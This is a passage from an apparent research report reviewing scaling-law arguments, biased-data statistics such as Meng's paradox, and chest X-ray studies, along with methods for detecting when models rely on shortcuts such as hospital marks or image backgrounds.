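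A model can memorise chance patterns in its training data, which lowers its training loss without helping on new examples. Kaplan and colleagues found that test loss fell as datasets grew, whereas it would have risen if such patterns increasingly dominated what models learn.

Testing on held-out data from the same source does not reveal systematic correlations such as the hospital tokens. The theorem therefore concerns the kind of spurious correlation that ordinary testing detects best.

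### Small exponents and fat tails

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, compare language models with simulations in physics and chemistry. One common method, Monte Carlo simulation, averages many random samples. Its error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so its exponent is 0.5 and cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times the work. For any exponent α, the same cut takes 10^(1/α) times the work.

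| Exponent | Where it comes from | Resources for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Monte Carlo error | 100 times |
| 0.32 | Frank, excess loss and data | about 1,300 times |
| 0.20 | *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws*, excess loss and data | 100,000 times |
| 0.1 | Coveney and Succi's reference value, total loss | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | Kaplan and colleagues, total loss and compute | 10^20 times |

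Coveney and Succi consider an exponent of 0.1 generous for language models and conclude that scaling cannot deliver the reliability that science requires. They also note that 0.1 is better than simulations that divide space into a grid achieve in high dimensions. Those simulations typically have an exponent of 2/d in d dimensions, which is below 0.1 when d is more than 20. In their comparison, a text of 100 ten-letter words has about 1,000 dimensions.

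Coveney and Succi suggest that the exponents are small because of how neural networks learn. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and passes the results through a nonlinear function. Inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) generally come out with a different distribution. Coveney and Succi regard this change as essential to learning, but it may also produce fat tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a bell curve. Estimating such a distribution accurately takes much more data. Errors in the tails could then accumulate, especially if models train on text that other models generated, a process they call degenerative AI.

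This mechanism is plausible but unproven. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that a non-Gaussian distribution need not have fat tails. The function in their worked example has an output that always lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot have fat tails.

Their estimate of how much more data is needed also appears to contain an error. For a fat-tailed distribution cut off at 100, they calculate that a measure of spread sensitive to extreme values is 100 times the standard deviation, so accurate estimates need 10,000 times as many samples. They define that measure with a fourth root but leave the root out of the calculation. With it included, the measure is about 3 times the standard deviation, and accurate estimates need about 10 times as many samples.

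Coveney and Succi add that chance correlations help keep the exponents small. They interpret Calude and Longo's share of compressible strings as the ratio of true to spurious correlations, which gives about 10^(−39) for a string of 1,024 bits. But a compressible string is a whole dataset with some regularity in it, so counting such strings does not count true correlations. Applied to a training set of 10^14 bits, the same formula would give 2 to the power of minus 13 trillion. At that ratio no model could learn anything from the data, but language models do learn from training sets of this size.

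### Later versions of the argument

*AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* (Coveney and Highfield, 2026) makes the stronger claim that language models cannot tell chance correlations from meaningful ones, so adding data lowers the ratio of signal to noise. Coveney and Highfield do not measure this effect, but their research plan for the next one to three years includes quantifying it. They propose building physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, into models so that fewer false patterns fit. This could help where scientists know the governing equations, though they accept that it may not work in fields such as economics.

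Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, are more positive about machine learning. They point out that most possible combinations in high-dimensional data never occur, and credit language models with finding the small region where useful solutions lie. They call this a remarkable achievement, despite the energy it uses and the lack of a theory to explain it.

In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) respond to two objections to the 2025 paper: that loss is not an error developers try to reduce to zero, and that the exponents look too small if one ignores the floor below which loss cannot fall. They reply that the returns from scaling remain small even when the floor is included. If the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of one third and the floor is 10% of the starting loss, the total loss falls with an effective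 exponent of only about 0.03 once the dataset has grown a millionfold.

The algebra is right, but a small exponent for the total loss can mean that the model has little left to learn. A model that predicts fair coin tosses soon reaches the lowest possible loss, ln 2, and its effective exponent is then zero even though it has learned everything it can.

Succi and colleagues also support an explanation of the exponents that does not involve chance correlations. It uses the *intrinsic dimension* d of the data, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe where most of the data lie. Filling a d-dimensional unit cube with small cubes of side s takes s^(−d) of them. If a model fits a straight-line approximation inside each small cube, its squared error is proportional to s^4. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of small cubes. Any d above 40 gives an exponent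 below 0.1, and abrupt changes in the data lower it further.

The competing explanation from Cagnetta and colleagues, based on measured properties of text, also does not require chance correlations to become more numerous as datasets grow. Since either explanation could account for small exponents, the exponents are weak evidence that such correlations increase.

Coveney, Succi or both co-wrote each of these four physics papers, and Succi edited the one by Coveney and Highfield. The papers develop a single line of argument and do not confirm it independently. Succi and colleagues answer two objections about the exponents, but the weaker part of the case is the step from Calude and Longo's theorems to language models.

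### A wall or a cost

Coveney and Succi define a wall as a change in the sign of the exponent, so that more resources make accuracy worse, which this report calls negative returns. They accept that the exponents are still positive, or "wall-free, for now", but regard the debate about a wall as marginal because improving accuracy already takes too many resources. Their argument is therefore about diminishing returns, despite the paper's title. As an illustration, they suppose that information grows as the 0.1 power of the amount of data. If the data doubled every year, the information would double only every ten years.

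How much this matters depends on how far the loss needs to fall. In a simulation, a tenfold smaller error gives one more correct decimal place. Cutting a language model's loss from 3 nats to 0.3 would require raising the typical probability it assigns to the actual next word from 5% to 74%. Ordinary text is not that predictable, so no amount of data would achieve this. Smaller reductions may still be valuable, particularly if gains in reliability compound over long tasks.

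Coveney and Succi call loss a "pseudo-metric" because a lower loss does not always mean better answers. This strengthens their warning against treating falling loss as proof of scientific accuracy. But it also weakens their estimate of the resources needed, since the exponent for loss then doesn't show how much data a given improvement in accuracy requires.

The paper's main example of poor returns is GPT-4.5, which it describes as much larger than its predecessor but not substantially better at mathematics or science. It deliberately leaves out models trained to reason in writing, although it expresses doubt that they will scale sustainably. The addition experiment with the two DeepSeek models showed that this kind of training can greatly improve results without a larger model.

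### Diminishing returns from logic

In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) derives diminishing returns differently. Majumdar considers a fixed set of tasks, each with a probability of coming up, and a series of increasingly capable systems. A system's score, U(n), is the probability that it can solve a randomly chosen task. The proof assumes that the mix of tasks never changes and that each new system can solve every task the previous one could. The score therefore never falls, and because it cannot exceed 1, the gains from one system to the next must approach zero.

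This result holds for any score that never falls and has a maximum, such as the percentage of a book that someone has read, so it does not depend on logic, despite the title. The proof also does not show when gains will shrink. A series of systems could score 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, with each gain larger than the last, before levelling off.

The assumptions are also doubtful in practice. People give more capable systems harder tasks, which changes the mix of tasks. A new model can also lose abilities that an older one had, for instance if it relies more heavily on a shortcut. The proof assumes this never happens, which excludes negative returns from the start.

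Majumdar also bounds the size of each gain for prediction tasks. The system combines many hypotheses and gives less weight to those that take longer to describe. Allowing slightly longer hypotheses changes the score by at most twice the total weight of the hypotheses previously left out. But the calculation averages the loss over the system's own predicted probabilities rather than actual outcomes, so it does not bound the improvement in real accuracy.

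Majumdar presents the logical results in a separate section and states that it is not part of the proof of diminishing returns. The main result is Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a consistent system of rules can express enough arithmetic, and a computer could list its axioms, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Every system in the series that reasons by such rules therefore leaves some tasks unsolved. But these tasks might have zero probability in the mix of tasks that people actually use, and then they would not lower the score.

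## The view that the choice of data matters more than the amount

Some researchers think developers pay too much attention to a dataset's size and too little to its composition, meaning its sources and their proportions. They accept that more data usually helps, and they don't expect chance patterns to overwhelm a model. The clearest statement of their view comes from survey statistics, where a small random sample can be more accurate than millions of volunteered answers.

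### What a biased sample is worth

Suppose someone has data on a share f of a population and uses the average in the data to estimate the average in the whole population. Meng (2018), a Harvard statistician, showed in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* that

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

- σ is the standard deviation of the quantity, which measures how much it varies from person to person.
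- √((1 − f)/f) depends only on how much of the population the data cover. It is zero for complete data and grows as f shrinks.
- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's value and whether the dataset includes that person. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.

To prove the formula, let R be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and let G be the quantity of interest. The sample average of G is the population average of R·G divided by f, the population average of R. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. This covariance is ρ times σ times √(f(1 − f)), the standard deviation of R, and dividing by f gives the formula. The proof doesn't depend on how people entered the dataset, so the formula holds for any dataset whose recorded values are true.

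Even a tiny ρ can cause a substantial error when the population is large. Meng compared a survey from the 2016 US presidential election with the actual votes and estimated ρ at about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, which means his voters were slightly less likely to report their preference. Suppose half of the 231.6 million eligible voters support some candidate, and a survey records the preferences of 1% of all eligible voters (2.3 million people) with ρ = 0.005. The survey then overstates the candidate's support by 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. This happens if 1.05% of the candidate's supporters answer the survey but only 0.95% of opponents do.

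A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n, so a sample of about 400 would typically also be off by 2.5 points. The 2.3 million answers are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people.

A researcher who mistook the 2.3 million answers for a random sample would calculate a margin of error of about 0.06 points, roughly a fortieth of the real error of 2.5 points. If another 2.3 million people answered, doubling the response rates to 2.1% and 1.9%, the sample average and its error would stay the same, but the calculated margin would shrink by about 30%. The researcher would then be more confident in an equally wrong figure, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

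For any f and ρ, the number of random draws that a dataset is worth is approximately f/((1 − f)ρ²).

| Share of the population recorded | Worth in random draws, ρ = 0.005 | Worth in random draws, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 400 | about 4 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 400 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 1,600 |

Half of the US electorate is about 115 million people. If the correlation between being included in the data and the quantity being estimated were 0.05, which many researchers would dismiss as negligible, an estimate from all 115 million would be as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

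The formula concerns averages, and Meng left the harder problem of predicting individual cases to a later paper. The formula still applies to testing models, because accuracy on a test set is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. If the photographs that a model classifies correctly are slightly more likely to be in the test set, the measured accuracy will tend to be too high, and adding photographs selected in the same way will make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

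### Vaccination surveys

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a large-scale test of Meng's argument. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, 2021) compared surveys of first-dose vaccination among American adults with official figures. The largest survey, Delphi–Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. It overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021, and a Census Bureau survey with 75,000 responses per wave overestimated it by 14 points, according to Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* (2021). *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding in Internet-Based Epidemiology* reports that an online Axios–Ipsos survey with only about 1,000 responses overestimated uptake by about 5 points.

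The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.5, so an error of 17 points is typical of a random sample of about nine people ((0.5/0.17)² ≈ 9). Selection may not explain the whole gap, since some respondents could have misreported whether they were vaccinated and official records can lag. But these problems would have affected all three surveys, and the smallest survey's estimate was still the closest to the official figure.

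*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India. A survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a designed survey with about 2,700. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Of these surveys, 29 differed significantly from the official rates, and the median error across all 34 was 9.8 points.

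### How pooling data creates a shortcut

Developers often enlarge a training set by adding a second source, which can create a spurious correlation that neither source contained. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied this in four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as one hospital. Edema (fluid in the lungs) is present in 26% of the 192,000 images in one collection, CheXpert, but in only 2% of the 113,000 images in another, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

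If a developer pools the two collections, CheXpert supplies 63% of the images but about 95% of the edema cases. Within either collection alone, every image comes from the same hospital, so the hospital can't help a model find edema. In the pooled data, the hospital and edema have a correlation of about 0.31, and a model that can recognise the hospital can use it as a shortcut.

The photographs from the bird reserve, described earlier, weakened a shortcut instead. But if nearly all the birds at the reserve had been waterbirds, and its camera had left a recognisable tint, the model would have learned from the new photographs to associate the tint with waterbirds.

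A model can benefit from the shortcut and still use what the X-ray shows. Suppose an X-ray shows signs that are five times as common in people with edema as in people without it. If the model also takes the hospital into account, the probability of edema is about 64% for a CheXpert image and about 10% for an NIH image. With a cut-off of 50%, the model reports edema in the CheXpert image and misses it in the NIH image, although the lungs look the same.

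These probabilities are correct as long as the two rates don't change, so using the hospital as a predictor raises average accuracy on the pooled data. But the model will miss many of the NIH patients who have edema, and its probabilities will be wrong at a third hospital that uses similar scanners but has a different rate.

Compton and colleagues divide the pooled images into a shortcut group, where predicting from the hospital alone gives the right answer, and a leftover group, where it does not.

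| Images | Approximate number | Answer from hospital alone | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, edema | 50,000 | right | shortcut |
| NIH, no edema | 111,000 | right | shortcut |
| CheXpert, no edema | 142,000 | wrong | leftover |
| NIH, edema | 2,400 | wrong | leftover |

Learning more about lungs should not make a model less accurate on any group. If accuracy rises on the shortcut group and falls on the leftover group after pooling, the model has probably started to use the hospital as a shortcut.

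### Results for 108 combinations

Compton and colleagues used nine labels: seven diseases, "any disease" and "no finding". For each label, they trained one image model on data from one of four hospitals and another on data from that hospital and one of the other three, which gives 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 comparisons. They repeated each training run three times. They tested both models on held-out images from the two hospitals, divided the images into four groups by hospital and by whether they had the label, and measured accuracy on the worst group.

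Adding data should have helped here, because the second training source was the same hospital that supplied half of the test data. Yet worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose on the shortcut group and fell on the leftover group, as one would expect if the model was using the hospital to make its predictions. The declines in the other ten may have a different cause.

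Pooling changes both the composition and the size of the training set. To separate the two effects, Compton and colleagues randomly removed images from the pooled data until the set was the same size as the original hospital's. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51% of comparisons, so the extra images had offset some of the harm from the new correlation.

A model trained to identify which of the four hospitals an X-ray came from was right 73% of the time using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image, compared with 25% for guessing. Models trained only to detect disease also learned enough information to separate the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals that were not in their training data. The metal token from the pneumonia case is therefore only the most visible kind of hospital mark, and cropping it out would leave many others.

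The harm depended on the disease. Adding data almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and seldom helped with pneumonia, although both diseases are much more common at some hospitals than at others. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a model gains more from relying on which hospital an image came from. For most diseases, adding a hospital did more harm the rarer the disease was there. A simple regression on the disease and the ratio of its rates at the two hospitals gave predictions that correlated at 0.57 with the actual changes in worst-group accuracy.

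This last result suggests that part of the loss comes from the cut-off for reporting disease. A model trained on many healthy patients from the second hospital may give lower disease scores to patients there, even if it distinguishes sick from healthy patients as well as before. A lower cut-off for that hospital might recover some of the missed cases. Worst-group accuracy was also low to begin with, at a median of 16% for pneumonia and 36% for cardiomegaly, so many of these comparisons are between two models that are too inaccurate for hospital use.

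### Balancing the sources

One remedy is to *balance* the sources, so that the disease is equally common in each and the hospital no longer predicts it. Compton and colleagues did this by removing images without the disease from the hospital where it was rarer. For edema in CheXpert and NIH, that would mean discarding about 104,000 images, or 92% of the NIH collection, and keeping the 2,400 with edema and about 6,800 without it.

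In 45 of the 47 comparisons where pooling had lowered worst-group accuracy, balanced data gave better results than the full pooled data. But balanced data from the two hospitals gave better results than data from the single hospital in only 33 of those 45, so in the other 12 the developer would have done better to leave the second hospital out. Balancing also reduced worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 comparisons where pooling had helped, probably because it discarded so much data. When Compton and colleagues kept the amount of data the same, balancing did harm less often.

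Balancing has another problem besides lost data. It removes the overall correlation between hospital and disease, but the two can still be related among images that look alike. Suppose edema makes an image lighter, and so does one hospital's scanner. An image could then be light because of either one. A faint mark that suggests which hospital the image came from helps the model decide between them, so the model still has a reason to use the mark, even though edema is equally common at both hospitals.

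This can happen only when the image doesn't fully reveal the hospital, because otherwise the mark gives the model no new information. Compton and colleagues take this theory from earlier work by Puli and others. Their results are consistent with it, since balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), the disease whose models retained the least information about the hospital.

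Complete balance is even harder to achieve in text. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four phrases labelled by sentiment: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good".

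Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. The same argument applies to longer combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much removes the meaning. They don't know whether a good middle point exists or whether an algorithm could find it.

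By this argument, any correlation with a word or phrase may be spurious, because some context can always reverse the meaning of that word or phrase. This definition is stricter than the one based on where people will use the model. Under that looser definition, a hospital needs to remove only the correlations that are likely to change between the training data and its patients.

Equal groups may not be necessary. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated a simple classifier's average accuracy across four groups, such as the four combinations of bird and background, for many mixes of those groups. They assumed that the core and spurious features follow bell curves. An equal mix scored 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes scored at least 91.8%. They then trained image and text models on 343 mixes from each of four datasets and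 again found many unequal mixes that did about as well as the equal one.

Pan and colleagues also use their formula to decide which examples to collect next. They estimate how easily a model can learn the core and spurious features, then calculate which small change in the mix would raise the average across groups fastest. That change often differs from moving towards equal groups. In experiments with a fixed number of examples to add or remove, their method improved accuracy faster than balancing did. But they chose the three starting mixes because the theory predicted a large advantage there, so the results don't show how much the method would help with a typical dataset.

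They also used the method to decide how often to repeat examples from the smaller groups. On a version of Waterbirds, repeating examples until the groups were equal gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, and repeating them according to the formula gave 54.1%. Their comparison for removing examples is less useful because one of its figures must be wrong. For ordinary balancing, it lists a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% and an average across groups of 77.7%, but an average cannot be lower than its lowest value.

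### Pruning

A developer can also *prune* a dataset, keeping only the examples that seem most useful. Common methods select examples by a difficulty score, often based on how wrong the model is about each one during training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, argue that these scores mostly measure the spurious feature. Models tend to learn simple features first, so on Waterbirds a model learns the background before the bird. An ordinary gull on land then gets a higher difficulty score than a strange-looking gull on water.

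The method trains two models. The first gives more weight to examples that are already easy for it, so it relies heavily on the shortcut. The second has to learn what the first missed, which is mainly the bird. Each photograph therefore gets one difficulty score for the background and another for the bird. Without needing background labels, the algorithm first selects photographs whose background is misleading, then fills the remaining places with a range of the others.

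The table shows Fazla and Hashemi's results from training the same kind of model on different selections from Waterbirds. "Easiest" and "hardest" refer to EL2N, a widely used difficulty score.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 96.7% |
| Easiest 10% | 39.9% | 93.9% |
| Hardest 10% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| 10% balanced using background labels | 92.7% | 93.7% |
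| 10% chosen by Fazla and Hashemi's method | 91.9% | 92.8% |

The comparison supports both sides of the dispute. A well-chosen tenth of the images gave a worst-group accuracy almost 11 points higher than the full dataset did, though average accuracy dropped by 5 points. But a random tenth, which has roughly the same composition as the full dataset, gave a worst-group accuracy 19 points lower than the full dataset did, so the amount of data clearly matters when the composition stays the same.

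Waterbirds is a particularly favorable test of pruning, because only about 240 of its training images show a bird against the unusual background, and a 10% selection, or about 480 images, can include all of them. A small selection might not be enough in a dataset with very few counterexamples or many overlapping spurious correlations. The simpler scores were also unreliable. Choosing the hardest 10% worked well on Waterbirds, but on MetaShift, another image dataset, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.2%, compared with 73.2% for the full data.

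Fazla and Hashemi cite two related results from 2025. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that selecting data by common difficulty scores does not consistently give high worst-group accuracy. Mulchandani and Kim found that even a few examples with an easy spurious feature and a difficult core feature can make a model rely mainly on the spurious one. If so, removing those few examples could help more than adding many new ones.

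### Choosing which source to add

Balancing and pruning start from data that a developer already has. A hospital that has used all its own records must instead decide whether to add records from another hospital, and which one. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes this choice. More examples reduce error, but records from a different population make the training data less representative of the patients the model will serve.

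They measure this difference with a *divergence*, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records with a divergence of 0.1 from its future patients, and adds 3,000 records with a divergence of 0.5. If divergences simply averaged, the combined 4,000 records would have a divergence of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4, making them much less representative of future patients than the original 1,000.

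Divergences do not simply average, because the biases of two sources can cancel. If one hospital treats only younger patients and another only older ones, the two together may match the general population even though each alone is far from it. Shen and colleagues therefore introduce a correction, c, which is the weighted average of the sources' divergences minus the divergence of the combined set. For the usual measures, c is never negative. If the new source makes up a share a of the enlarged dataset, their lemma states that adding it cannot reduce the divergence when

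divergence of the new source − c/a ≥ divergence of the enlarged dataset

In the example with 1,000 and 3,000 records, c is zero and 0.5 is greater than 0.4, so the condition holds. If the sources' biases cancel, c is large and the condition can fail.

The lemma is of limited practical use on its own. To check its condition, a developer has to know the divergence of the enlarged dataset, which could then be compared directly with that of the original. The lemma also doesn't show that predictions get worse, because a higher divergence only raises a theoretical upper limit on the error. The actual error may still fall because the model has more examples.

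Shen and colleagues therefore ran experiments on records from the 12 largest hospitals in a US intensive-care database. They trained three kinds of model (logistic regression, a method based on decision trees and a neural network called an LSTM) to predict which patients would die. They usually trained on 1,500 patients from each hospital, and they tested on 400. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

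Adding one hospital's records could clearly improve the results at another or slightly worsen them. With logistic regression, records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Records tended to help more when a model trained on them alone did well at the target hospital (correlation 0.47).

Training a model on every candidate source would be slow, so Shen and colleagues looked for a quicker way to choose among them. They trained a simple classifier to tell the candidate hospital's patients from the target hospital's. An average score close to 0.5 for the candidate's patients means the classifier can't distinguish the two groups, and a score close to 1 means the groups differ greatly. The higher the score, the worse a model trained at the candidate hospital tended to do at the target hospital. The correlation was −0.30, so the score explains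 only about 9% of the variation. None of the comparisons by patients' age, sex or race had a significant correlation with performance.

Even this weak guide was useful in the cases the study examined. At hospital 199, logistic regression trained on the hospital's own records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding those from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it unchanged. These differences are small, and 400 patients at a typical hospital in the study include only about 20 to 40 deaths.

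The results for subgroups of patients were even less stable. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the drop. Even so, a source chosen to improve the overall result may not help every group.

### The case for adding data anyway

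People who expect scaling to keep improving models can point out that adding data raised worst-group accuracy, a deliberately strict measure, in 61 of Compton and colleagues' 108 comparisons. Compton and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Zech and colleagues, which found that training on two hospitals improved average accuracy on a test that included both. A developer who cares mainly about average accuracy, and whose patients come from the same hospitals in the same proportions as the training data, may have good reason to pool all the data.

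More capable models might also make better use of varied data. When Shen and colleagues replaced logistic regression with the LSTM, even data from the three least similar hospitals slightly improved the results at hospital 443. Compton and colleagues tested only one size of model and acknowledge that a larger one might benefit more from the extra images. They also stopped training when a measure of overall performance peaked. Pooling might have looked better if they had stopped when worst-group accuracy was highest.

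Pretraining on a large general dataset is another possible remedy. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend giving a pretrained language model a few examples of a task, or none, instead of training it further on a large dataset with its own shortcuts. But pretraining alone does not solve the problem. Compton and colleagues started from models pretrained on ImageNet, and these still learned to rely on which hospital an image came from. Those models were small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on curated web datasets.

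Relying on the choice of data also raises a practical problem, because judging composition requires information from outside the dataset, whereas a developer can count examples without knowing anything about future users. Meng points out that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, since it depends on the people missing from it. He could calculate it for the 2016 election only because the votes had been counted. Fazla and Hashemi's method doesn't need background labels, but it assumes that the features a model learns first are the spurious ones. If the core feature is easier to learn, the method could remove useful examples.

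A small random sample of the cases a model will face can supply much of the missing information, even if it is too small to train on. With 400 randomly chosen patients, a hospital can measure a model's overall accuracy to within about 5 percentage points, however large the training set was. The hospital would need to sample rare groups more heavily to measure worst-group accuracy, because 400 random patients from a population like NIH's would include only about eight with edema.

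## How reliance on shortcuts is detected

Testing a model on a random sample of future cases shows how often it is wrong, but not whether a shortcut is responsible. A model that identifies birds might miss gulls on land because it relies on the background, or because the gulls in those photographs are small and blurred. Researchers use six kinds of test to determine whether a model relies on a shortcut.

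| Method | What it needs | What it produces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group test | Labels for the suspected feature | Accuracy for each subgroup | Features nobody suspected |
| Controlled edit | A way to change one cue and nothing else | Changed predictions or lost accuracy | Side effects of the editing |
| Partial-input test | Inputs without their essential part | Accuracy from the remaining cues | Whether a model given the full input uses those cues |
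| Source probe | The model's internal numbers and each example's source | Accuracy at identifying the source | Whether the source affects predictions |
| Feature discovery | Access to a model's internals, and some human time | A list of suspect features | Cues that people can't recognise |
| Failure benchmark | A record of one model's errors | Accuracy on misleading inputs | Shortcuts that caused no errors in that model |

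### Comparing groups

The tester records the suspected feature for each test image and compares the model's accuracy on groups that share a label but differ in that feature. In the invented bird table, the model correctly classified 98% of waterbirds on water and 40% of those on land, so the background, or something correlated with it, makes a difference of 58 percentage points.

Small groups make the comparison imprecise. With 50 waterbirds on land, the figure of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The number of groups also doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, so two labels and ten attributes give 2,048 groups, most of them nearly empty.

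### Editing one cue

Pasting the same bird onto land and onto water removes other differences between the images, such as blur. But any new background can affect a prediction, so the tester also needs a control, such as a swap to another background of the same type. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) compares the two kinds of swap on 23,176 composite images of birds, measuring how far each moves the model's preference for its original answer. In three image-text models, swapping between land and water moved this preference 1.4 to 1.7 times as far as swapping within a type. The type of background therefore matters, but a new background of the same type still has well over half as much effect.

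Cutting and pasting an object can also cause a model to misclassify it. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, checked for this by pasting each object back onto its own photograph, and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800.

Li paired each of eight kinds of object with its own kind of background, such as trucks with the sea, which can be done in 40,320 ways. Li used 20 classifiers to find the hardest pairing, then tested it on new photographs with 20 other classifiers, of which 14 passed the pasting check. Their average accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the drop.

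The effect varied greatly between objects. The classifiers that Li used to find the pairing were 51 points less accurate on airplanes against buildings than on airplanes against plain grey, but only 4 points less accurate when the background was clouds. Their accuracy on dogs hardly changed with any background.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) uses such edits to score how much a model that answers questions about images relies on a cue. The score is the model's error rate after a misleading edit minus its error rate on a matched control. For example, a tester could erase the keyboard from a photograph of a desk, leave the monitor and mouse, and ask whether there is a keyboard. The control question asks about an unrelated object that is also absent from the edited photograph, such as a giraffe. If the model wrongly answers yes to the first question 40% of the time and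 to the second 5% of the time, its reliance is 0.35. The subtraction removes errors that come from a general tendency to answer yes.

Erasing an object may leave visible traces, so Mohammad and Younis also tried placebo edits on two models. These changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. With 100 edited images per cue, the score predicted well which of nine new models would be misled by handwritten stickers naming the wrong object (rank correlation 0.93). But reliance on written text was a weak predictor of reliance on the surrounding scene, so a model that passes a test for one cue can still fail a test for another.

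### Removing the essential part

A partial-input test checks whether cues that shouldn't be enough to answer a question can still predict the answer. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, applied it to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. They trained logistic regression classifiers, which add up weighted features, mainly on single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the questions (*n-grams*). These classifiers can't reason about law or space, so any success beyond guessing comes from superficial cues.

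Benchmarks differ in their number of possible answers, so Pacchiardi and colleagues measured success with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed accuracy and P_e is the accuracy expected from guessing. With two equally likely answers, an accuracy of 80% gives κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. Kappa exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on two, which covered corporate lobbying and spatial reasoning.

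To see whether language models use these cues, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the accuracy of 44 models from 11 families on questions that the simple classifier got right (the predictable questions) and on those it got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the predictable questions, but the evidence was moderate at best, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1 after correction for multiple comparisons. The predictable questions might also be easier. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the benchmarks contain shortcuts than that language models use them.

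Adding synthetic text to a dataset can introduce such cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examines a task in which a model must judge how a second sentence relates to a first. When language models had written the second sentences, a classifier that saw only those sentences, with a vocabulary of ten words, was more than 60% accurate. When people had written them, a classifier with ten words barely beat always guessing the most common label. Some of the words that predicted the label also did so in text from other language models, so testing on another model's text might not expose the shortcut.

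Benchmark designers can run this test before release. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about networks in which tokens move between places, includes a classifier that uses only simple counts, such as the number of places and tokens. On all six tasks, its accuracy stayed within about five points of a trivial baseline. Those counts are therefore not a useful shortcut, but other cues could be.

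A strong language model's success on partial input is harder to interpret. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer choices without the questions. GPT-5 still got 55.7% of a set of school science questions right. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often guessed the missing question and then answered it. Among the science answers reached this way, the guess matched the real question for 83% of the correct answers but only 9% of the wrong ones.

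A model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't always using a shortcut, because working out the missing question takes real knowledge. But some answers did depend on superficial cues, as when a model chose the one item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. A model's written reasoning is only weak evidence of how it reached its answer, as Balepur and colleagues acknowledge. Results also vary between models, so *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a majority vote of three language models to detect questions with shortcuts.

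### Probing for the source

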